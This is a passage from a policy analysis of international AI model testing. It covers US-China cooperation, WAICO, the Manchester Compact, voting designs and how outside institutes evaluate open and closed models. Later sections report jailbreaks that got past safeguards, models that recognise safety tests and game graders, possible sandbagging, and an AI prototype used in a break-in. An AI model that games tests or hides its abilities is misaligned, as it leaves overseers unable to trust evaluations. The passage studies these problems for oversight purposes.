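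### Countries outside the bargain

A deal between the United States and China would affect every country where people use American or Chinese models, and most of those countries would have no part in writing it. The two governments might pay much less attention to attacks on a country like Kenya than to attacks on each other. The deal would also leave out the expertise of UK AISI, which helped test K3, and some capable developers, such as Mistral.

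Supporters can reply that other countries would benefit anyway. If Moonshot fixed a dangerous flaw in a model before publishing its weights, people in Kenya would be safer too. A narrow deal could also grow. The third task on Yuyuan Tantian's list is to let more countries be heard, and China has proposed a world AI organisation open to all countries. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first in building trust with China if the federal government moved slowly. California could not make a treaty with China, but its laws matter more than those of most countries because many of the leading American labs are based in the state.

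Trump's speech in Shenzhen also strengthens the case for a narrow bargain, at least for now. He rejects global regulation, so he is unlikely to accept an international body with power over American companies, but he has already agreed with Xi to set up a dialogue and an alert channel.

### Kimi K3 under a two-country bargain

The dialogue did not exist in July 2026, when Moonshot released K3. If the two countries had already agreed to cooperate on testing before release, each could have made requests like these before the weights came out:

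| | What the United States could ask of China | What China could ask of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The date on which Moonshot planned to publish the weights | The same for American models such as Inkling |
| **Tests** | Cyber and biological tests of K3 without its safeguards, run in China | The same tests for leading American models, including closed ones |
| **Findings** | A short summary of whether K3 had reached an agreed level of danger | Early warning of any serious flaw that CAISI found in K3 |
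| **Response** | A delay in publishing the weights if it had | A promise not to use China's findings to justify a trade ban |

Neither side would have had to hand over unpublished weights, test questions or elicitation methods. CAISI would have had enough time to pass on an urgent warning from its early cyber tests in the eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights. China's tests would have needed to start earlier, while Moonshot was still preparing the launch. Even if K3 had passed, advance notice would have given American companies time to patch their systems before hackers could download the model.

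But the two governments would have struggled to keep these promises under their existing rules. Even under the voluntary framework that followed in August, Washington could not have guaranteed that Thinking Machines would submit Inkling for testing. China can put more pressure on its companies, but its filing rules would not have required Moonshot to pass cyber or biological tests. Moonshot would also have had reason to fear any arrangement that sent information about K3 to Washington while the White House was accusing the company of theft.

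## The case for a body open to all states

About 190 countries have no company that builds the most capable models. They use these models and can be attacked with them, but under a deal between the United States and China, or among a few allies, they would have to accept tests that others designed. Supporters of an open body think every state exposed to the risk should have a say in the rules, whether or not it has a lab to bargain with.

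There is a practical argument for a body open to all states, as well as one about fairness. If, as Ryan argued, countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write, then a country left out might let its data centres host a model that had failed tests elsewhere. This argument is more likely to persuade the United States and China because it appeals to their interests.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

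On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, a US export-control order required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

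Users abroad therefore lost the two models for 19 days. The practical harm was probably modest, since few customers can have built much on Fable in three days, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Americans lost access too. But the order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only as a side effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the US government did not publish the order. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, though Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. A ministry in Nairobi that relied on the model would have had no official explanation and no idea when it would come back.

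UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost the model along with everyone else. The Trump administration had until then encouraged other countries to buy American AI, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called the order a reversal.

The episode is good evidence that other countries depend on decisions made in Washington, but weaker evidence for an international body, because no body the United States would plausibly join could overrule its export controls. Members might at most persuade the United States to promise notice and a reason before cutting off their access to a model they use.

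### What the host institutes know

Countries without leading labs also depend on others for information. The American and British institutes test some models before release, and other governments see only what these two choose to share. Even countries as large as Germany and Italy take part in the International Network only through the European Union. Both signed its founding statement, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) does not list either among the ten initial members.

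At the Network's first meeting, members promised to share findings and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the two institutes to decide what is appropriate. They would ask whether information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, they would share it with the Network. If either answer is yes, they would hold it back for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one at a time.

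| What to do | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| **Share by default** | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, software for running tests, definitions of an AI incident |
| **Decide case by case** | Early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, test results once a model is on the market |
| **Withhold for now** | Test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

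Thurnherr argues that sharing would also benefit the two host institutes, because common standards would give developers less reason to move to a country with lax rules, and foreign institutes could take on some of the work. But companies may stop sharing secrets with an institute that leaks them, which is a serious problem if the institute has no legal power to demand access. Sharing methods too widely also risks creating a research "monoculture" in which every institute tests in the same way and misses the same flaw.

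Even if Britain and the United States followed this proposal, Kenya's institute might not learn that a model was dangerous until after its release. Learning this late could still help with a closed model, but not with one whose weights were already public. A one-line warning that a model had reached an agreed level of danger would reveal much less than full test results, and could go to every member before release. Thurnherr thinks future work should divide the categories more finely, and such warnings look like a good place to start.

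The proposal also reflects the weak legal position of the two institutes. The European Commission, by contrast, can now compel developers to cooperate, so it risks less by annoying them and could perhaps share more, within its duty to protect trade secrets.

### China's organisation and the United Nations

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had been inviting every state to join. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation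 Agreement* (2026).

The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but no Western or strongly Western-aligned country, as India's World points out. Kenya is the only country on SESEC's list that also belongs to the International Network.

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building members' skills and access to AI, matching AI suppliers with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. Model testing is not one of them, but India's World adds that the mandate covers technical standards, and the Council can set up working groups, so WAICO could take up testing later.

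SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. WAICO therefore answers the complaint about representation better than any Western arrangement does. But China proposed it, hosts it and has by far the strongest labs of any member. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the standards or simply adopt China's. A contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* called China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warned Europe not to dismiss it. One test of WAICO will be whether its other members ever get to examine a Chinese model before release.

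WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The UN has its own scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). The panel reviews existing research and does not test models, but it could help a government without its own institute understand published test results and see what they leave out.

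The UN also holds a dialogue on AI governance in which every member state can speak. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that at the July 2026 session, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. An Asian diplomat quoted in the article said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Those countries can speak for themselves in the dialogue, though nobody is required to act on what they say.

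On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in the post, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading countries. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of that successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

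### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said in September 2026 that Britain's expertise and its ties with America, China and the EU could make it an "honest broker" on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

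- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principle on independent experts comes closest to an evaluation agreement, but the announcement did not settle who would choose the experts or what they could see. A government could claim to satisfy the principle by using its own institute. That would protect national sovereignty, but everyone else would have to trust the institute's findings without checking them. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these may settle some of the open questions.

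Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, which may help them more than the Compact does. After the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A country without an institute could ask UK AISI to help it test a model that its hospitals planned to use. It would depend on the UK for its information, but it could train its own staff in the process.

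The G20 is a poor fit for a body open to all states. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so Kenya is represented only through the African Union. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the Compact. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a report in Politico, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Burnham could avoid some of these problems by opening the Compact to any state that wants to sign, as France did with the Paris Call, but states that objected could then stay away.

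### Who would sit and who would vote

A new body would need rules about who decides. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* separates several choices, including how many votes each state has, how large a majority must be, and whether some states have permanent seats. Most treaties give each member one vote, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024). Two older technical agencies give every member a vote in a general assembly but leave much of the work to a smaller group.

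The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a 35-member Board. The outgoing Board picks the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAEA divides the world into eight regions, and the Board also picks the most advanced state from each region the ten do not cover. This usually brings the total to 13, and the full membership elects another 22 to balance the regions.

Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) elect its 36-state Council in three classes. Eleven seats go to the states most important in air transport, 12 to those that contribute most to facilities for air navigation, and 13 to states chosen so that every region is represented.

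The table applies each design to AI. The named states are one plausible selection, and governments would certainly argue about it.

| Design | Who might sit | Votes for a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| **One state, one vote** | All 193 UN members | 97 |
| **IAEA model** | Ten advanced states: the US, China, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Then Brazil, Russia and South Africa for their regions, and 22 elected states | 18 of 35 |
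| **ICAO model** | 11 states that build models, led by the US and China; 12 that supply chips, electricity or testing, such as the Netherlands, Norway and Malaysia; 13 regional states, such as Kenya | 19 of 36 |

If each state had one vote, the United States and China could lose by 191 to 2 on a question about their own companies, so neither would be likely to join such a body if it had real power.

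The IAEA model guarantees them seats but not a veto. The 22 elected states could outvote the other 13 on ordinary questions. The IAEA's Board needs a two-thirds majority for its budget, which is 24 votes if every member votes, so the 22 would need at least two of the 13 to join them. Africa would have at least five seats, South Africa's and four elected ones. Choosing the ten would be hard because only two or three countries have labs at the very top, and the other places would depend on whether the Board counted researchers, chips or the quality of weaker models.

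In the ICAO model, any two classes could outvote the third. The model also suits AI because a country without a lab could earn a seat by contributing something useful, such as testing expertise. Taiwan would be an awkward omission because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. However, it is not a UN member and could not expect China to agree to its joining.

The IAEA model looks like the most realistic of the three because the strongest states know in advance that they will always have a seat on the board. They might still refuse to let 33 other governments vote on whether an American or Chinese company may release a model. They would have much less to lose if the board could only set testing methods and issue warnings.

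### Pooling money instead of votes

Countries without leading labs could also rely less on the countries that have them. Kendall said in April that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Such a group could share a testing institute, build a model together, or both.

A shared institute is much easier to afford. If ten countries each paid £20 million a year, they would have £200 million a year, enough for a serious testing body but probably not for a model that could compete with the best. They could begin by testing open-weight models. They would still need developers' consent to test closed ones, but a company might be more willing to deal with one competent institute than with ten small ones.

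The United States could not switch off a model that a group of countries owned jointly, although American export controls could still keep the group from getting the chips to build one. Adapting an existing open-weight model would be cheaper, but the group would inherit any hidden flaws in it. A new model near the frontier would give the group something to trade for access to other countries' models, but it would also add another dangerous model that someone would have to test.

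Joint projects often give more votes to states that pay more, which can bring back the inequality the members were trying to escape. Suppose five countries pay 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the cost, hold votes in the same proportions, and need two-thirds of the votes to decide anything. The largest can block every proposal because the other four have only 60%. The smallest affects the result only if the two largest vote in favour and the other two vote against. The group could reduce this imbalance by also requiring a majority of the member countries.

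### Vetoes, delays and leaks

Critics of open bodies often point to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which decides by consensus. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* describes an agreement on investment supported by 126 members, more than three-quarters of the membership, including 90 developing countries. A single member's objection was enough to keep the agreement out of the WTO's rules. It came back to the General Council six times between March 2024 and February 2025.

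Many of the states that an open body is meant to represent want to keep consensus, even though it gives every state a veto. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) reports that the African Group, the least-developed countries and India have all defended consensus against proposals to weaken it. Without it, a small country has few ways to stop a large one. ICAO offers a compromise in which two-thirds of its Council can adopt a technical standard, and a state that cannot comply must tell the others how its practice differs. Under similar rules for AI, no single state could block a standard, but a major AI power could opt out of the part that mattered most.

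An open body would also be slow to set up. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and about 15 months passed before the first member ratified the agreement, even though it contains no demanding rules on testing. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after it began selling the model. Supporters can reply that states could agree on the rules once and leave the testing to permanent staff, without voting on each model. IAEA inspectors, for example, do not wait for a vote before visiting an ordinary power station. Events may also speed things up. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could lead to global coordination and that governments should prepare for one. Planning now is sensible for that reason, but it would be grim to depend on a crisis.

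More members usually means weaker rules, because the agreement has to satisfy the most reluctant of them. Weak rules are a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. The European Union could accept a weak global minimum and keep its own stricter tests for closed models, but dangerous open weights released in one lax country can spread everywhere.

Test results would also be more likely to leak if every government received them. The IAEA handles a similar problem by having its own staff keep the details of nuclear plants confidential, while governments receive the conclusions. An AI body could do the same and send governments only warnings and summaries. Companies would still worry that some staff were secretly working for their home governments, and the body would have to earn the companies' trust before they gave it unreleased models.

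### Kimi K3 for states that want a cheap model

K3 came out within a day of the WAICO ceremony in Shanghai, and many of WAICO's members had good reason to want it. A ministry that generated a billion tokens a month would pay about $15,000 for K3's output, compared with $50,000 for Fable's. The ministry could also keep its own copy of K3's weights, which may have mattered as much as the price after what happened to Fable in June.

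To run K3 independently, however, a ministry would need at least 20 Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model's 1.56 terabytes of weights. Many governments could afford that, but the rest would have to use a cloud company or Moonshot's own service, and someone else could cut off their access to either.

An open body could have added biological tests to the American and British institutes' cyber assessment, and checked whether K3's safeguards worked in Swahili or Indonesian as well as in English and Chinese. But unless Moonshot cooperated, or China made it do so, the body would have had to wait until the weights were released to do most of this.

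It is much less certain that members would have voted to delay the weights if K3 had failed. A country with poor hospitals has a lot to fear from a model that helps someone make a virus, but it may also have schools and businesses that cannot afford an American model. Giving such countries a vote might lead to looser rules on open-weight models than Amodei or Just Security would accept. Supporters of an open body would say these countries should weigh the risk for themselves, since they would bear much of it.

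## Whether a model can be judged without its developer's help

All five proposals need somebody to test models whose developers may not want to help. How much a tester can do alone depends mainly on whether the model is open, closed or unreleased, and much less on its country of origin.

### Weights, paid access or nothing

A tester who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private machines, repeat tests as often as necessary, train the model further and study its internal calculations. The developer never sees the questions and cannot end the tester's access. A tester who uses a closed model without the developer's help has only an ordinary customer's access. The developer can log the questions, change the model partway through testing or close the account, and the model's safeguards may block requests the tester wants to try. Outsiders cannot test either kind of model before its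 release unless the developer helps them.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model on sale | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous abilities** | Testable | Testable as far as the safeguards allow | Not testable |
| **Safeguards** | Testable in the model itself, but not the filters on the developer's own service | Testable as customers meet them | Not testable |
| **Effects of modification** | Testable | Testable only if the developer sells fine-tuning | Not testable |
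| **Training data** | Hidden, unless the developer publishes it | Hidden | Hidden |
| **Use inside the company** | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Hidden training data makes even an open model's test scores hard to interpret, because a high score may only mean that the model saw the answers during training. Models used only inside the company that built them can be a more serious problem. The OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face in July was not on sale, so no outsider could have tested it beforehand without OpenAI's help.

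The European Union has found it easier to test Chinese open models than an ally's closed one. It waited three months for access to Anthropic's strongest model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By October, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were testing Chinese open-weight models, which nobody had to grant them access to. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reported that the tests also covered American and European systems. The two bodies run the Chinese models on secure infrastructure, according to Ofonagoro's *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

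### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has the longest public record of testing Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. By September 2026 it had assessed at least five more models, the latest being Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

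| Model | Time from release to published assessment | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | CAISI tested it in the month of its release, November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | Tested in April 2026, published on 1 May | Similar to GPT-5, an older American model |
| **GLM-5.2** | 31 days | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
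| **Kimi K3** | 7 days | Well below the best American models at hacking |
| **GLM-5.3** | 34 days | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

Some of the delay is administrative. NIST (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished it. But even a quick assessment usually comes after the weights are public. The K3 assessment came out in time only because Moonshot sold access first. Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It wanted to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment still appeared about three weeks after the weights were released.

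Outside tests are useful even when a developer publishes its own results. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks without looking at the results, and two of them used non-public questions.

One of these, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were much closer on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, where they scored 90% and 96%. DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests, but PortBench also requires longer and more independent work, which could by itself explain why the gap is wider there.

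### Kimi K3 in seven days

The K3 assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July included ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. A complete success earns 16 points.

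K3 scored 32% of the available points, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The models strongest at hacking achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without human help. Ten attempts are too few to show how often, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

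The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm cost the model nothing. Because of K3's hosting arrangements, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. This also made it harder to give K3 an overall cyber score. CAISI normally combines many benchmarks with a method from exam marking called item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

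chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It could use only ExploitBench for K3, so K3's score is less certain than the other models' scores.

K3 was unusually easy to test for a closed model because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The safeguards on the public versions of Claude and GPT interfere with such tests, so the institutes tested the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which customers cannot do. A Chinese institute that bought access to Claude would probably learn much less about its hacking ability than CAISI learned about K3's.

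### A score that rose from 4% to 52%

Outside testers can also badly misjudge a model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, far below the older GLM-5.2's score, although other people had reported that the new model was better at hacking.

The institute's staff checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never used the tool that submits an attack for marking, so it scored nothing on those tasks even if it had written one that worked. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. They could not say how much each change had contributed.

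| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan's institute, at first** | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| **Japan's institute, new settings** | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not rerun |
| **CAISI** | 21.4% | About 61% | 38.1% |
| **Z.ai** | No cyber results published | About 54% | Not tested |

The corrected figures agree fairly well. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is higher at least partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute allowed one. A model that solves a task one time in five has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of solving it at least once in three attempts.

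A developer's published results can partly make up for its absence. A tester who gets 4% when the developer reports 54% knows to look for a mistake. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar check, which CAISI makes before relying on its own setup. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public benchmarks and used a prompt Z.ai had published for mathematics questions, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. But this works only for abilities the developer chooses to report, and few companies would want to publish how well their model could help someone make a virus.

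### What the model could become

A test of an open-weight model as published covers only the unmodified version, but someone planning a serious crime may well modify the model first.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how little can be learned from an ordinary safeguard test. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build attacks but stated no criminal purpose. CAISI called its results a lower bound because it did not test any version of the model with the safeguards removed.

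Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but UK AISI also found recent open models easy to test. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

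Testers should therefore treat the safeguards as gone and ask how dangerous the model would be if a skilled person trained it further for a harmful purpose. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found it still did worse than o3, a closed model already on sale. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights.

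An outside tester could do the same with K3 now that the weights are public. It would be expensive, and the tester would have to build a more dangerous model and keep it secure. Governments have mostly done something easier. UK AISI did not try especially hard to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and thought it had slightly underestimated them as a result. The Japanese case suggests the error can be much larger, since GLM-5.3's score rose more than tenfold without extra training.

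Even a careful test goes out of date, because attackers will still have K3 next year and will have better tools. Testers should leave a margin between the ability they measure and the level they consider dangerous, and retest widely used models as methods improve. It is unclear how large the margin should be.

### Models that recognise a test

Some tests look at what a model chooses to do instead of what it can do. They are less reliable if the model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, looked for this ability in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the lab adapted a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. The researchers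 then checked whether the model treated the situation as a test.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A few months earlier, Chinese models had scored close to zero. V4 Pro's reasoning sometimes described a scenario as probably fictional. The researchers attributed its low score to weaker reasoning, not better alignment, so later DeepSeek models may well score higher.

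K3 also seems to reason about tests a great deal. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* covers 2,544 runs of the model. In about 61% of them, K3 mentioned a grader or a reference answer, or speculated about how the test was written. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28% of its runs. K3 sometimes tried to satisfy a grader that did not exist. These figures are not comparable with Neo's, because the tasks were different.

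Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that recognises a hacking test will usually still try to succeed, and it cannot fake a working attack. A low score is harder to trust because the model could be holding back, although a model that recognises the test might also try harder than usual.

The damage is much greater when testers want to know whether a model would deceive or sabotage its users. Suppose a model behaves well in 90 of 100 runs, but recognises the test in 60 of them and behaves well in all 60. It behaves well in only 30 of the other 40, so it misbehaves in 25% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test, compared with 10% overall. Testers could discard the 60 runs if they could identify them, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The bias can also go the other way, since a model may misbehave because it treats a scenario as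 fiction with nothing at stake.

Chinese models are not unusual in this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, higher than any of the Chinese models in Clement Neo's results. Neo, the lab's founder, told Chow that developers' own tests might not reflect how a model behaves after release either. But a developer can watch how its model behaves when customers use it, which outsiders cannot do. Open weights help a little, because testers can look in the model's internal calculations for signs that it recognizes a test, even when it doesn't mention one.

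### A government testing its rival's models

CAISI's duties give it an obvious interest in finding fault with Chinese models. NIST sets out those duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the agency's new name. The agency assesses the AI systems of "adversaries", including for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". It also represents American interests against burdensome foreign regulation and helps to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

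CAISI's published results are mixed, though. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of the public attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model worked as an agent. The joint report that played down K3's hacking ability came out a day after the White House accused Moonshot of theft, when a more frightening result would have suited the White House.

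Bias could more easily affect the choice of tests. To compare safeguards, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models as their developers offer them to the public, with filters. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests, and CAISI acknowledged that the results could differ there. The comparison is fair for assessing the risk from a criminal who downloads the weights, but much less fair for a business choosing between Z.ai's service and Anthropic's.

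CAISI's defenders can reply that anyone with the weights can repeat its tests. Japan's institute did roughly that with ExploitBench. 日本時事新聞 reports an estimated cost of about $679 and a running time of just over 74 hours for all 41 tasks on GLM-5.3. Almost any government could afford this. Japan is an American ally, so its agreement with CAISI might not persuade Beijing, but its score was also within about two percentage points of Z.ai's.

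Much of CAISI's other work is harder to repeat. PortBench and CAISI's tests of hijacking and biology are private, because developers could train on the questions if they were published. The private tests cast the most doubt on DeepSeek's claims, so outsiders have to take some of the most interesting results on trust. They also cannot repeat the American half of a comparison when CAISI has used a version of Claude or GPT with safeguards off. This may partly explain why CAISI's score for Opus 4.8 was higher than Japan's.

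Private testing companies could provide another check. Irregular, whose mistake let Meta's model reach the internet, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. But Irregular has worked for Meta, so Z.ai could object to it too. A joint test with a Chinese institute would be more convincing, if the two governments could agree on the questions.

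### What outsiders can establish

Outsiders can prove that an open-weight model has a dangerous ability. If GLM-5.3 builds a working attack, the result holds regardless of who ran the test or whether Z.ai cooperated. Outsiders can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone else may bring it out with better settings or more training. They can reasonably conclude that a model is far from dangerous if several testers have tried hard to show otherwise, including with modified versions. Without the developer's help, though, they can reach that conclusion only after the weights are published.

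Testing a foreign developer's model is little harder than testing a domestic one if the model is open. If it is closed, testers can still examine what the company sells, as the American and British institutes did with K3, but the company or its government can end their access. The June order that barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos would have stopped a foreign institute from testing them through paid access.

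When a developer won't cooperate, evaluators who buy access to a closed model as ordinary customers can still show that it is dangerous as sold, for instance by getting it to carry out an attack. If the model refuses every request, they learn that its safeguards work against the methods they tried, but not what it could do if someone stole the weights or the company used it internally without safeguards. They can't learn either of these things before the company puts the model on sale.

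## How far open-weight and foreign models trail the leading closed ones

Suppose testers find that an unreleased Anthropic model can break into hospital networks, and Anthropic holds it back. If Moonshot publishes an equally capable model six months later, hospitals will have had six months to patch their systems, which is why UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. An agreement that covers only cooperating developers can't give defenders much more time than that. Most AI policy assumes that a few companies control the strongest models, as Clark pointed out in *Import AI 465* (2026), and a published model as strong as K3 contradicts that assumption.

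Researchers usually measure the gap by working backwards from the release of an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time between the day a model's weights came out and the day the first closed model with an equal or better score went on public sale. Closed developers may have reached the same score earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be longer.

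The figures for open-weight models are also a fairly good guide to foreign (non-US) models, because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open. In May 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scored 152.

### Six estimates for GLM-5.2

Estimates of the gap differ a lot even for a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and made its own comparison with Anthropic's models. CAISI and UK AISI ran their own tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

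| Who compared it | Kind of test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Z.ai** | Standard coding tests | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| **yaroslavvb** | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| **CAISI** | General ability, including a private test | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| **CAISI** | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| **UK AISI** | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
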